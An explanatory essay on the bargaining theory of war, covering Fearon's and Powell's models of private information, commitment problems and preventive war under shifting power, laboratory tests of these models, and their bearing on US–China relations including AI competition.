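# Shifting power and bargaining: why a rising state delays settlement, and what that means for the United States, China and AI

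## Why states that could settle sometimes fight

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a stretch of territory, and each could try to take it by force. Because fighting kills people and costs money, some way of dividing it should leave both states better off than a war would. The theory asks why they sometimes fail to agree on one. James Fearon (1995) gave the theory its best-known form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in widely used textbooks it has since displaced an older approach, which explained wars by what the attacker hoped to gain. That approach had difficulty explaining why most pairs of states, including some with serious quarrels, never fight each other.

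### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4. Each state also loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

A therefore prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any that leaves it more than 0.3, so A's share must be below 0.7. The divisions that give A between 0.5 and 0.7, which both states prefer to war, make up the bargaining range. If they settle on 0.6 for A, each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the two states' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs (here 0.2), because that is what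 the states save by not fighting.

Both states in the example expect to gain from a war, by 0.5 and 0.3. This doesn't explain why they would fight, though people often say it does, because both would still do better by settling. A lopsided balance of power doesn't explain war either. Even if A were certain to win, it would lose 0.1 by fighting, so B could hope to keep up to 0.1 of the prize by settling. The balance of power affects how much each state gets, but doesn't by itself affect whether they fight.

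In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) considers a state that is dissatisfied with what it has. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the prize. A would rather fight than accept that share, but B would rather concede enough to satisfy A than fight, so the border moves without a war. The two states cannot both prefer war to their current shares, because their war values add up to 0.8 while their shares add up to 1.

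The result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither leader likes gambling for its own sake (each would take half the prize for certain over a coin toss for all of it), and that the states can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon thinks these assumptions are mild. The model also assumes that peace costs nothing, but Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state might fight if arming forever to deter a rival would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

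A bigger simplification is that each state acts as one rational person. In practice, leaders make mistakes, and some gain from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon sets both possibilities aside, though he says they matter a good deal in practice, and Lake and Wan call doubts about leaders' rationality the main challenge to the theory. The model is probably best read as a benchmark that shows how even sensible leaders who weigh the losses can end up at war.

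Fearon gives three reasons why states might fight instead of settling. Leaders may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. Or the prize may be impossible to divide, an explanation he considers logically sound but less convincing.

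### Private information and bluffing

Suppose that A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own chance at 0.7, so at least one of them is wrong. A now insists on more than 0.5 of the prize and B on more than 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole, so no division satisfies both. A small disagreement would still leave room for a settlement, because with these costs the range of divisions both would accept disappears only when the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

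Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, provided that it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia and could have tried to correct the Russians' mistake. But, as Fearon explains, the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and telling them how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Slantchev describes a similar choice in 1950, when China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. Showing them might have kept American forces out of the North, but it might also have led the American air force to destroy them. The United States saw no preparations and took this as a sign that China would stay out.

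War can also happen when the two sides agree about who is stronger but one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose again that A has a 0.6 chance of victory, but now A thinks there is a 40% chance that war would cost B 0.1, as before, and a 60% chance that it would cost B 0.3. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but will accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3. Demanding 0.9 therefore gives A a 60% chance of getting 0.9 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.5 to it, for an average of 0.74. That is better than a certain 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and runs a 40% risk of war.

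A can't find out whether B is willing to fight just by asking. If saying "we are ready to fight" earned a smaller demand, B would say it even if its costs of war were high, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings. The German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A state can make its warnings more believable by taking a costly step that a less determined state would hesitate to take, such as mobilising troops. But mobilisation persuades partly because it creates a danger of war.

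Powell sees two weaknesses in this explanation. First, after a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength and resolve quite well, yet some wars last much longer than that. Second, Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, whereas in the standard models full information leads to a deal. Fearon himself concedes that evidence is lacking on hidden military strength. If it often mattered, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that their own chances of victory were worse than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case. Leaders do often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, so the explanation looks stronger for resolve than for military power.

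### Prizes that cannot be divided

A quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. A throne can't be divided, but the claimants could in principle have taken turns. States can also pay each other or trade one issue against another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate building contracts. When states don't try such arrangements, Fearon suspects that the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize.

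Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation. In the running example, suppose the prize can't be split, so the two states agree to draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance for A. On average A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, against 0.5 and 0.3 from a war, so both should prefer the draw. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing unless it fights, and by fighting it could still expect 0.3. B therefore has no way to guarantee that it will abide by the result. Powell's view seems right. It leaves two explanations, private information and commitment problems, and treats indivisibility as a case of the second.

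### Promises without an enforcer

In most countries, someone who loses a lawsuit has to accept the ruling because the police will enforce it. States have no such authority above them. Political scientists call this absence of an enforcer anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. Fearon argues that anarchy explains why a state is able to attack, but not why it would choose a destructive war over a less destructive deal. He therefore finds the older argument, that wars happen because nothing prevents them, incomplete. Anarchy is an obstacle to settlement only when a deal gives one side a reason to break it and nobody can stop that side.

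Some promises are still credible. Slantchev calls a promise credible if the state that made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. States that expect to deal with each other for years may keep their word because breaking it would lose them future cooperation. This incentive is weaker when one betrayal could settle the matter for good. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. Both would gain from a promise to leave each other alone, but neither can rely on it without a sheriff to enforce it, since whoever was shot could not retaliate later.

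The equivalent between states is a large advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if B does. To give up the chance of a surprise attack, A needs more than 0.65 of the prize and B needs more than 0.45, which add up to more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He gives more weight to a different commitment problem, which arises when one state expects to become stronger.

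### Power shifts and two kinds of settlement

So far we have assumed that each side's chance of victory is fixed. A power shift is a change in what each side could gain by force or pressure. It can come from faster economic growth, a new weapon or a political upheaval, and sometimes from a concession that strengthens the state receiving it. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.8, while the costs of fighting stay the same. A is then the rising state and B the declining state.

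| | Now | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| What A can expect from a war | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| What B can expect from a war | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

A bargaining range of the same width exists at both dates, but it moves in A's favor. Both states would now accept a division that gives A 0.6, but after the shift A would rather fight than keep it. A would not need to fight, because it could demand new terms, and B would do better to grant them than to fight.

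A shift in power has a size, here 0.2, and a speed. The two states can adjust their terms a little at a time if the change takes twenty years, but not if it happens within one. In these models, large and rapid shifts are the dangerous ones, because the declining state could lose more than the rising state can credibly offer it today.

Much depends on whether the settlement is binding, meaning neither state can revise it later, or revisable, meaning either can. Under a binding settlement at 0.6, B keeps its 0.4 after the shift. Under a revisable one, B has 0.4 for now but can expect at most 0.3 later. A treaty described as permanent may still be revisable in this sense, if a stronger party can reopen it and nobody will enforce the original terms. Powell compares the problem to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court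 afterwards.

A may sincerely want to promise B that it will not ask for more, since the promise could spare it a war while it is still weak. In Fearon's account, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, but B distrusts the promise because it knows A will have reason to ask for more once it is stronger. The rising state can partly remedy this by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack.

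The same questions now arise over AI. The United States leads China in AI, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Whether the United States gains by waiting for better terms depends partly on whether its lead will grow, which people dispute. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that the United States should widen its lead first, because China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that racing ahead could lead to the United States being overtaken, to war, or to humans losing control of AI.

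## Why a declining state may reject a deal it would like to keep

A declining state that can't rely on the rising state's promises will fight only if the best peace it can expect is worth less to it than a war today. Otherwise, it can accept that its terms will get worse and take what it can in the meantime. A game with two periods shows how war can become the better choice.

### A worked example

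A is again the rising state and B the declining one. They dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the revenue from a province this decade and next, and they value both periods equally. In each period A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. War costs each state 0.1 once, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. B would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second.

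We can solve the game by working backwards from tomorrow. Tomorrow, B could expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war, so A will offer it 0.2 and keep 0.8. Today, B could expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from a war, because a victory now would bring it the prize in both periods. To prevent a war, A can offer at most today's entire prize, which is worth 1. With tomorrow's 0.2, B would get 1.2 from peace, which is less than 1.3, so B fights.

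| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Everything to B today, new terms tomorrow | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Binding agreement: 0.7 for B in both periods | 0.6 | 1.4 |

If the agreement were binding, both states would do better under it than in a war, and B would be happy to keep it. B rejects it because A will revise it once A is stronger.

The shortfall is only 0.1. If A could guarantee B 0.3 tomorrow instead of 0.2, peace would be worth as much to B as war, and A would end up with 0.7 instead of 0.5. A loses 0.2 because it can't credibly promise B the extra 0.1. A could also secure peace by giving B some other asset worth 0.1 to B today, but in this game it has nothing else to give.

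Fearon points out that B has a similar difficulty. If B could commit to fighting tomorrow rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining strength wouldn't fall, and it wouldn't need to fight today. But a war tomorrow would bring B only 0.2, so A has no reason to believe that B would refuse an offer of 0.2.

Suppose instead that B's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Tomorrow B could expect 0.4 from a war, so A must offer it 0.4 then. A must also offer B 0.9 today, which it can do. B gets 1.3 in total, as much as from a war, and A gets 0.1 today and 0.6 tomorrow, which beats the 0.5 it would get by fighting. A accepts poor terms today because it gains by waiting. With these numbers, A can keep the peace as long as B's chance tomorrow is at least 0.4.

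This threshold depends on who makes the offers. If B made them tomorrow, it could demand 0.4 even with a 0.3 chance of winning, since A would get only 0.6 from a war. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to B, and the states would settle. B would prefer to fight today only if its chance of winning tomorrow fell below 0.2. In a real negotiation neither side usually dictates the terms, so the threshold probably lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

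### Fear of the later peace

In the example, A never attacks B, and B doesn't expect it to. Fearon stresses this because people usually explain preventive war by the fear of a later attack. In his account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon argues that the United States fought the Gulf War of 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining leverage through oil. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled much of the world's oil, though it would not have invaded the United States.

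Private information plays no part either, since the two states in the example agree on their chances of winning, today and tomorrow.

Fearon applies the argument to 1914. German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would back the Slavic states in the Balkans more aggressively and endanger Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks the fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war. He doesn't claim that this fear caused the war on its own, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia.

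### Fearon's condition

Fearon's own version of the game has no last period. The declining state fights if

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the rising state's chance of winning today, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is its chance from tomorrow onwards. The declining state's one-off cost of war is *c*<sub>B</sub>, on a scale where the prize is worth 1 per period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of receiving 1 a period from now, and it is higher for more patient states.

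Fearon's condition comes from the same comparison as before, with B choosing war if it is worth more than peace. A prize worth 1 in every period has a total value of 1/(1 − δ), so a war today gives B (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − *c*<sub>B</sub>. If B accepts peace, it gets at most the whole prize today. From tomorrow on, A takes *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ) in every period, the most it can demand without provoking a fight, and B gets the rest. The condition follows from requiring B's war payoff to exceed its peace payoff and rearranging.

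With δ = 0.5, all future periods together count for as much as the present one, so the game resembles the two-period example. If A's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.025, so B fights. If it rises only to 0.5, the left side is negative and A can keep the peace. With δ = 0.9, even the smaller shift leads to war, because the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.001. Patience can help states keep their promises, but here it makes war more likely, because a patient state gives more weight to the long run of worse periods ahead, and one generous period can't make up for them.

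As δ approaches 1, the right side shrinks to almost nothing, and any sudden shift in A's favor becomes enough to cause war. That result seems too strong, and it arises because a one-off cost is tiny compared with a prize that lasts forever. Powell makes this objection to a related model of Fearon's about territory, and prefers to assume that war destroys a fixed share of everything the states are fighting over.

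### Powell's condition and the three kinds of commitment problem

Powell starts with a more general problem. Two parties divide something valuable in every period but can't commit to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in a share, though this destroys some of the value, and the amount each could lock in changes over time. The parties will fail to settle if

δ*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) > *V* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)]

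*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) is what A could expect to get by using force in period *t*, after subtracting the damage, and *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) is the same for B. *V* is the value of the whole prize over all periods, or 1/(1 − δ). The left side measures how much A's position improves if B lets one period pass. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the improvement exceeds the saving.

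Suppose that δ = 0.9, that war destroys a tenth of the prize's value, and that A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 today to 0.7 tomorrow. The whole prize is worth 10. If they fight now, A can expect 2.7 and B 6.3, so peace would save 1. If they fight tomorrow, A can expect 6.3, which is worth about 5.7 today. A therefore gains about 3.0 by waiting, which is more than peace would save, so it can't credibly offer B enough to prevent a war now.

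The condition is hard to meet because it assumes that B could get everything that peace saves tomorrow. It doesn't hold in the two-period example with a fall to 0.3, where B fought only because A made the offers. When it does hold, letting B make the offers instead doesn't prevent a fight.

For very patient states, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a sudden rise of more than about 0.11 satisfies the condition. If it destroys half, no rise can, because Δ would have to be greater than 1.

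Fearon described preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over sources of power as separate commitment problems. Powell worried that "commitment problem" would become a label for any war without another explanation, so he looked for something more specific that the three had in common. He found that in each, a state that chooses peace now faces a stronger opponent later.

A first-strike advantage works the same way as preventive war, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. In the earlier example, A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, so waiting could lower A's chances by 0.3 even though neither army has grown. If the states are patient and war destroys a tenth of the prize, a gap of more than about 0.11 between those two probabilities rules out a settlement, which is the same threshold as for preventive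 war.

When states dispute a source of power, such as a mountain pass, the concession itself causes the shift. A state that gives up the pass will be easier to attack, and so will have to concede more later. The same threshold applies here, so the state may reject the deal if handing over the pass would change the odds by more than about 0.11 all at once.

Powell's condition also covers models of coups and civil wars, and he describes a similar problem between factions within a state. Suppose winning a war would help the ruling faction stay in power, while a settlement would make it more likely to lose power. The country would be richer under the settlement, and the opposition could in principle compensate the rulers for the added risk. But the opposition would have no reason to compensate them once it took office, so the rulers may prefer a larger share of a poorer country. The declining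 party in this case is the government, and the state itself may not be declining.

The theory is less helpful when the rising state starts the war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state wants peace so that its power can keep growing. Yet Germany and Japan, which they class as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War. The models may still explain wars that declining states start, but they can't explain every war during a power shift.

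### Slow shifts

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) showed that slow, persistent shifts in power can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so a reader could wrongly infer from it that gradual change is safe.

In a variation on Powell's example, war destroys a fifth of the prize and δ is 0.99, so the whole prize is worth 100. A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in eight steps of 0.05. B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 by fighting at once. If A's chance were going to rise by only the first step, A could credibly promise B as much as 72, so they could settle.

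But A will keep getting stronger. After eight steps it could secure 56 by force, which is worth about 52 today, and it won't accept a deal worth less. Even if A gives up the entire prize until then, B can get at most about 48. B does better by fighting, although no single step would have given it a reason to.

Speed still matters, because the outcome depends on how far power will shift within the time that the states care about. If the same rise took eighty steps, A could credibly promise B about 73, because it would have so long to make concessions before reaching full strength.

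War may also begin some time after the states foresee the decline. If the two-period game had an extra period at the start, with B's chance of winning still at 0.7, B could expect 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.0 from fighting immediately. It could also expect 2.0 from accepting 0.7 of the prize in the first period and fighting in the second. A could expect 0.8 either way. If both states even slightly prefer to delay the costs of war, they will settle at first and fight just before B's decline begins. A period of calm is therefore weak evidence that a declining state has accepted its decline.

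### Laboratory tests

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, turned this argument into a game for students at Nanjing Audit University. Each round had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight ended the round, and its winner took all 20 tokens. In the basic version, fighting cost each player 5 tokens, and the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second.

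A fight in the first stage was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, on average. A fight in the second stage was worth only 1 token and would also cancel the first-stage division, so a rising player who had given up all 10 tokens in the first stage had no reason to give any more in the second. The declining player could therefore expect at most 10 tokens from a deal, less than the 11 from fighting in the first stage, and should always fight at once.

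Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. In one version the declining player started with a 70% chance of winning, which made a fight worth 9 tokens and a peaceful deal possible. In another, the rising player's offer for the second stage was binding. Other versions let the players chat for two minutes before each round, kept the same pairs and roles throughout, or changed the cost of fighting. In all, 470 students each played 20 rounds of one version.

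| Version | Value of fighting first, in tokens | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding offers | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Chat beforehand | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner throughout | 11 | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% |

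Declining players had good reason to distrust their partners. In the basic game, rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of 0.47 tokens out of 10. They could announce a more generous plan beforehand, but these announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought.

The comparison with binding offers is the best test of the commitment problem, because the value of fighting stays at 11 tokens. Fighting fell by about 12 percentage points when offers were binding. It might have fallen further if rising players had promised more. In 42% of cases, they promised less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from fighting. When they promised at least 11, 32% of declining players fought, compared with 60% when they promised less. The smaller power shift is harder to interpret because it made a deal possible but also made fighting less profitable,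 and players might have fought less for that reason alone.

In the basic game, more than 40% of players kept the peace, although the theory predicted that all of them would fight. Some may have preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble with a slightly higher average. Ten tokens was also half of the total, which many people would consider fair. A concern for fairness could also lead to fighting. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but declining players often insisted on 10. Rising players learned to offer 10, and fighting almost disappeared in the later rounds.

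Chatting reduced conflict more than binding offers did, even though nothing said in the chat was enforceable. It seems to have helped players agree on an equal split, either by giving the declining player all 10 tokens at once or by dividing each stage in half. Declining players rejected offers of 5 tokens about two-thirds of the time without a chat and less than a third of the time with one. The theory gives no weight to such talk, which mattered a good deal to these players.

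Abbink and colleagues also describe earlier experiments. Dustin Tingley (2011) varied how much the future mattered and found more preventive wars when it mattered more, as Fearon's condition implies. In a different bargaining game, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) found that payments between the players reduced conflict only if they were binding. But Kimbrough and colleagues (2015) found that players sometimes accepted the result of a coin toss that either was free to ignore.

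Experiments like this can show that the mechanism works on real people, at least to some extent. An experimenter can make a promise binding and hold everything else fixed, which historians can't do for Russia in 1914. But experiments can't show how often commitment problems cause wars, and a conflict rate of 57% among students can't be used to estimate the odds of war between two governments. Leaders risk many lives rather than the few yuan the students stood to lose, and they decide with advisers over weeks or months.

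The direction of the effects is more likely than their size to carry over to governments. For the result on chatting, even the direction is uncertain, because diplomats already talk to each other and a government may find it harder than a student to accept an equal split as fair. The game also left out much of what makes real power shifts hard to manage. The rising player could not attack, and neither player could speed up or prevent the shift. Both players knew exactly when the odds would change and by how much, while governments have to guess.

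## When a rising state gains by waiting

A rising state has a reason to put off any settlement, since its terms will improve. But if the declining state can credibly threaten war today, it can make the rising state concede more now in return for the better terms it will get later.

In the two-period war model, if B's chance of winning stays at 0.7, A keeps 0.3 of the prize today and 0.4 tomorrow, or 0.7 in total. If B's chance falls to 0.5 tomorrow, A still gets 0.7 in total, because it gains 0.2 tomorrow but gives up 0.2 today in return. A binding agreement that gave A 0.35 in each period would be worth just as much, so A has no reason to prefer waiting. If B's chance falls to 0.3, war follows and A gets only 0.5, so it would have been better off not rising.

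A does better when B doesn't see the change coming. Suppose B expects its chance of winning to stay at 0.7, accepts 0.7 of the prize today, and discovers tomorrow that its chance has fallen to 0.3. A then gets 1.1 in total. This gives A a reason to play down its growth while it is weak. Once A is strong, it needs B to recognize its strength, because B won't make concessions to power it doesn't believe in. Fearon suggests that a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realize.

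B's leaders might also foresee the decline but not care much about it. If they value tomorrow's share half as much as today's, they will accept 0.85 of the prize today, and A gets 0.95 in total. They will fight only if they value tomorrow's share more than 0.8 times as much as today's.

| B's chance of winning tomorrow | B's outlook | A's share today | A's share tomorrow | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
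| 0.7 | Expects no change | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Foresees the fall | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | Foresees the fall | War | War | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | Foresees it, but values tomorrow half as much | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | Doesn't foresee it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A rising state can also gain by waiting when war would be too destructive to threaten credibly, as it may be between two nuclear powers. If B would lose more in a war than the whole prize is worth, A knows that B would rather concede than fight. The two can still put pressure on each other through sanctions, tariffs or courting allies, and the more powerful side will usually get more of what they dispute.

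### The price of a permanent deal

Suppose that neither state can go to war and that each period's split matches current power. A gets 0.3 now and 0.7 later, for a total of 1.0. A permanent deal at the current split would give it 0.3 twice, or 0.6, so it refuses. A permanent even split would give it 1.0, the same as waiting. B also gets 1.0 either way, since it has 0.7 now and 0.3 later. The even split is therefore the only permanent deal that neither state would turn down, but neither has much reason to make it, because both do as well by waiting.

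But rivalry usually leads both states to spend money on arms, lose trade and run some risk of an accident. If this lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 over the two periods, waiting is worth only 0.9 to each. A will now accept any permanent share of at least 0.45, and B will accept any deal that gives A no more than 0.55.

If B offers 0.3, which fairly reflects the present balance, A will refuse because the offer ignores its future power. B could easily conclude that A doesn't want a settlement at all, even though A would sign at 0.5. A would accept 0.3 only if it lost 0.4 from rivalry rather than 0.1.

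The share A demands also depends on how long the deal will last. If A expects 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in each of the next nine, waiting is worth a total of 6.6 before subtracting losses from rivalry, so A will want about 0.66 per period in a ten-period deal. If the deal expires before the shift, A could accept a share much closer to 0.3.

Two states that forecast the shift differently may find no permanent split that both accept. Suppose A expects to have 0.7 tomorrow, while B thinks A will have only 0.5. Leaving aside the costs of rivalry, A wants a permanent share of at least 0.5 and B will concede at most 0.4. If rivalry costs each of them 0.1, the only share for A that both would accept is 0.45. A permanent deal is possible only if the gap between their forecasts of tomorrow's split is no larger than their combined costs of rivalry. This is one reason the opposed forecasts of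 the American lead in AI matter.

All this assumes that a permanent deal would be binding. If A could reopen the terms later, it would lose nothing by accepting 0.3 now, and B would gain nothing by offering more. So a rising state that bargains hard over a treaty probably expects to have to keep it.

### Why lasting deals can take longer to reach

Even without a power shift, states may hold out for better terms. Many political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to keep dealing with each other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that states must first agree on which deal to enforce. The longer a deal will last, the more each side gains from better terms, and so the more reason both have to hold out.

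In his model, two states can choose between two deals, one better for each of them. Both would prefer either deal to none. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, and both suffer from the lack of an agreement until one gives in. In the second stage, after they agree, each could gain briefly by cheating but would lose the other's cooperation for good. States are more likely to keep a deal if they care about the future, can detect cheating quickly and would suffer badly from a breakdown. Between equally powerful states, lopsided deals are harder to sustain than even ones, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

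If the first stage isn't over at once, the average delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* is the first state's share under the deal it prefers and *y* is its share under the other deal. Each year without an agreement, the first state loses *c*<sub>1</sub> and the second loses *c*<sub>2</sub>. Both discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are both 5, and *r* is 10%. The average delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. If *r* is 5%, the average delay doubles to two years, and the chance of agreement in the first year drops to about 39%. More patient states stand to gain more in total from the better deal, and a year's delay matters less to them.

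He also considers the case where neither state knows how much the other loses by waiting. The state that loses less holds out longer. With a discount rate of 10%, a state whose yearly loss from delay is 1.5 times what it could gain per year from the better deal gives in after about four years. If the loss is 1.1 times the gain, it holds out for about seventeen years. A state might therefore accept a long stalemate partly to convince its rival that it can endure one.

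The result depends a lot on there being only two possible deals. Fearon points out that in bargaining models where states can propose any division and know each other's costs, they typically agree immediately, however patient they are. When they don't know each other's costs, some models predict long delays and others almost none. So the result is a reason to expect standoffs in some negotiations over lasting deals, but not all. Tingley notes that most research, including most experiments, has found that repeated dealings lead to better outcomes for the group.

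The early Cold War is Fearon's main historical case. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever. He wrote that American military potential gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, and that "this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished." Dulles expected the Soviets to tire of the arms race first and thought the eventual terms would be worth its cost. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista instead thinks most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could realistically have reached.

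More than thirty years later, the United States did use the collapse of Soviet power to make long-term gains in Europe, according to a book by Joshua Shifrinson discussed in Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*. It's hard to say whether this vindicates Dulles, because the arms race was expensive and dangerous, and nobody knows what terms the Soviets would have accepted in 1955.

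Verification was another obstacle. The Soviets refused to let inspectors in because they expected them to spy, and states have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they can't monitor. In 1963 the two sides agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each could detect the other's tests from outside its territory. Satellites later let them count each other's missiles, and Fearon thinks the main difficulty in the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements was who would back down over which weapons.

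Trade talks offer some evidence that deadlines reduce delay. In the Kennedy Round of global trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. But in talks over the following decades, they let several such deadlines pass. Governments also tend to agree quickly on short-lived arrangements, such as propping up a currency, whereas Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands. Fearon admits that these comparisons are rough, because he has no direct measure of how much leaders discount the future.

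### Time horizons

A leader's time horizon is how far ahead the leader looks, or how much weight the leader gives to later years. It affects what terms the leader will accept in a permanent deal. Suppose again that rivalry has no costs. If A values tomorrow half as much as today, it will accept a permanent share of about 0.43 instead of 0.5. If B values both periods equally, it will concede up to 0.5, so both sides would accept a share for A between about 0.43 and 0.5.

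If A is patient and B is impatient, A wants at least 0.5 and B will concede no more than 0.43. B prefers to keep its large share now and cares less about what it will get later. The two may get along well from year to year without ever reaching a permanent settlement.

The political scientist David Edelstein (2017) thinks something close to this often happens. He describes both sides as facing "now-or-later dilemmas": the declining state can try to hold its rival back now or leave the problem for later, and the rising state can press its claims now or wait. In the 1920s Britain was preoccupied with its economy and did little about the long-term threat from Germany. The German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, could safely put off Germany's demands, and the two countries cooperated more than one might have expected.

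Edelstein, in *Over the Horizon*, finds similar cooperation when other states began to rise, including Germany in the late nineteenth century and the United States around 1900. He argues that leaders hesitate to act against a distant threat while they are unsure what the rising state will want, and meanwhile hope to benefit from working with it. Declining states may later regret what they gave up. An article in War on the Rocks explains American cooperation with China the same way, saying that China was biding its time while Washington dealt with more immediate threats.

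Edelstein's cases show that decline need not lead quickly to confrontation, but they are weaker evidence that short time horizons are the reason. In the Modern War Institute's review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Albert Wolf objects that Edelstein doesn't explain how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a separate measure, one may infer shortsightedness from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. A farsighted leader who doubted that the rival would keep growing, or thought it would stay friendly, might have cooperated too. Edelstein told Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that he doesn't know whether time horizons belong to states or to individual leaders. If they belong to leaders, an election could change how long a state is willing to wait.

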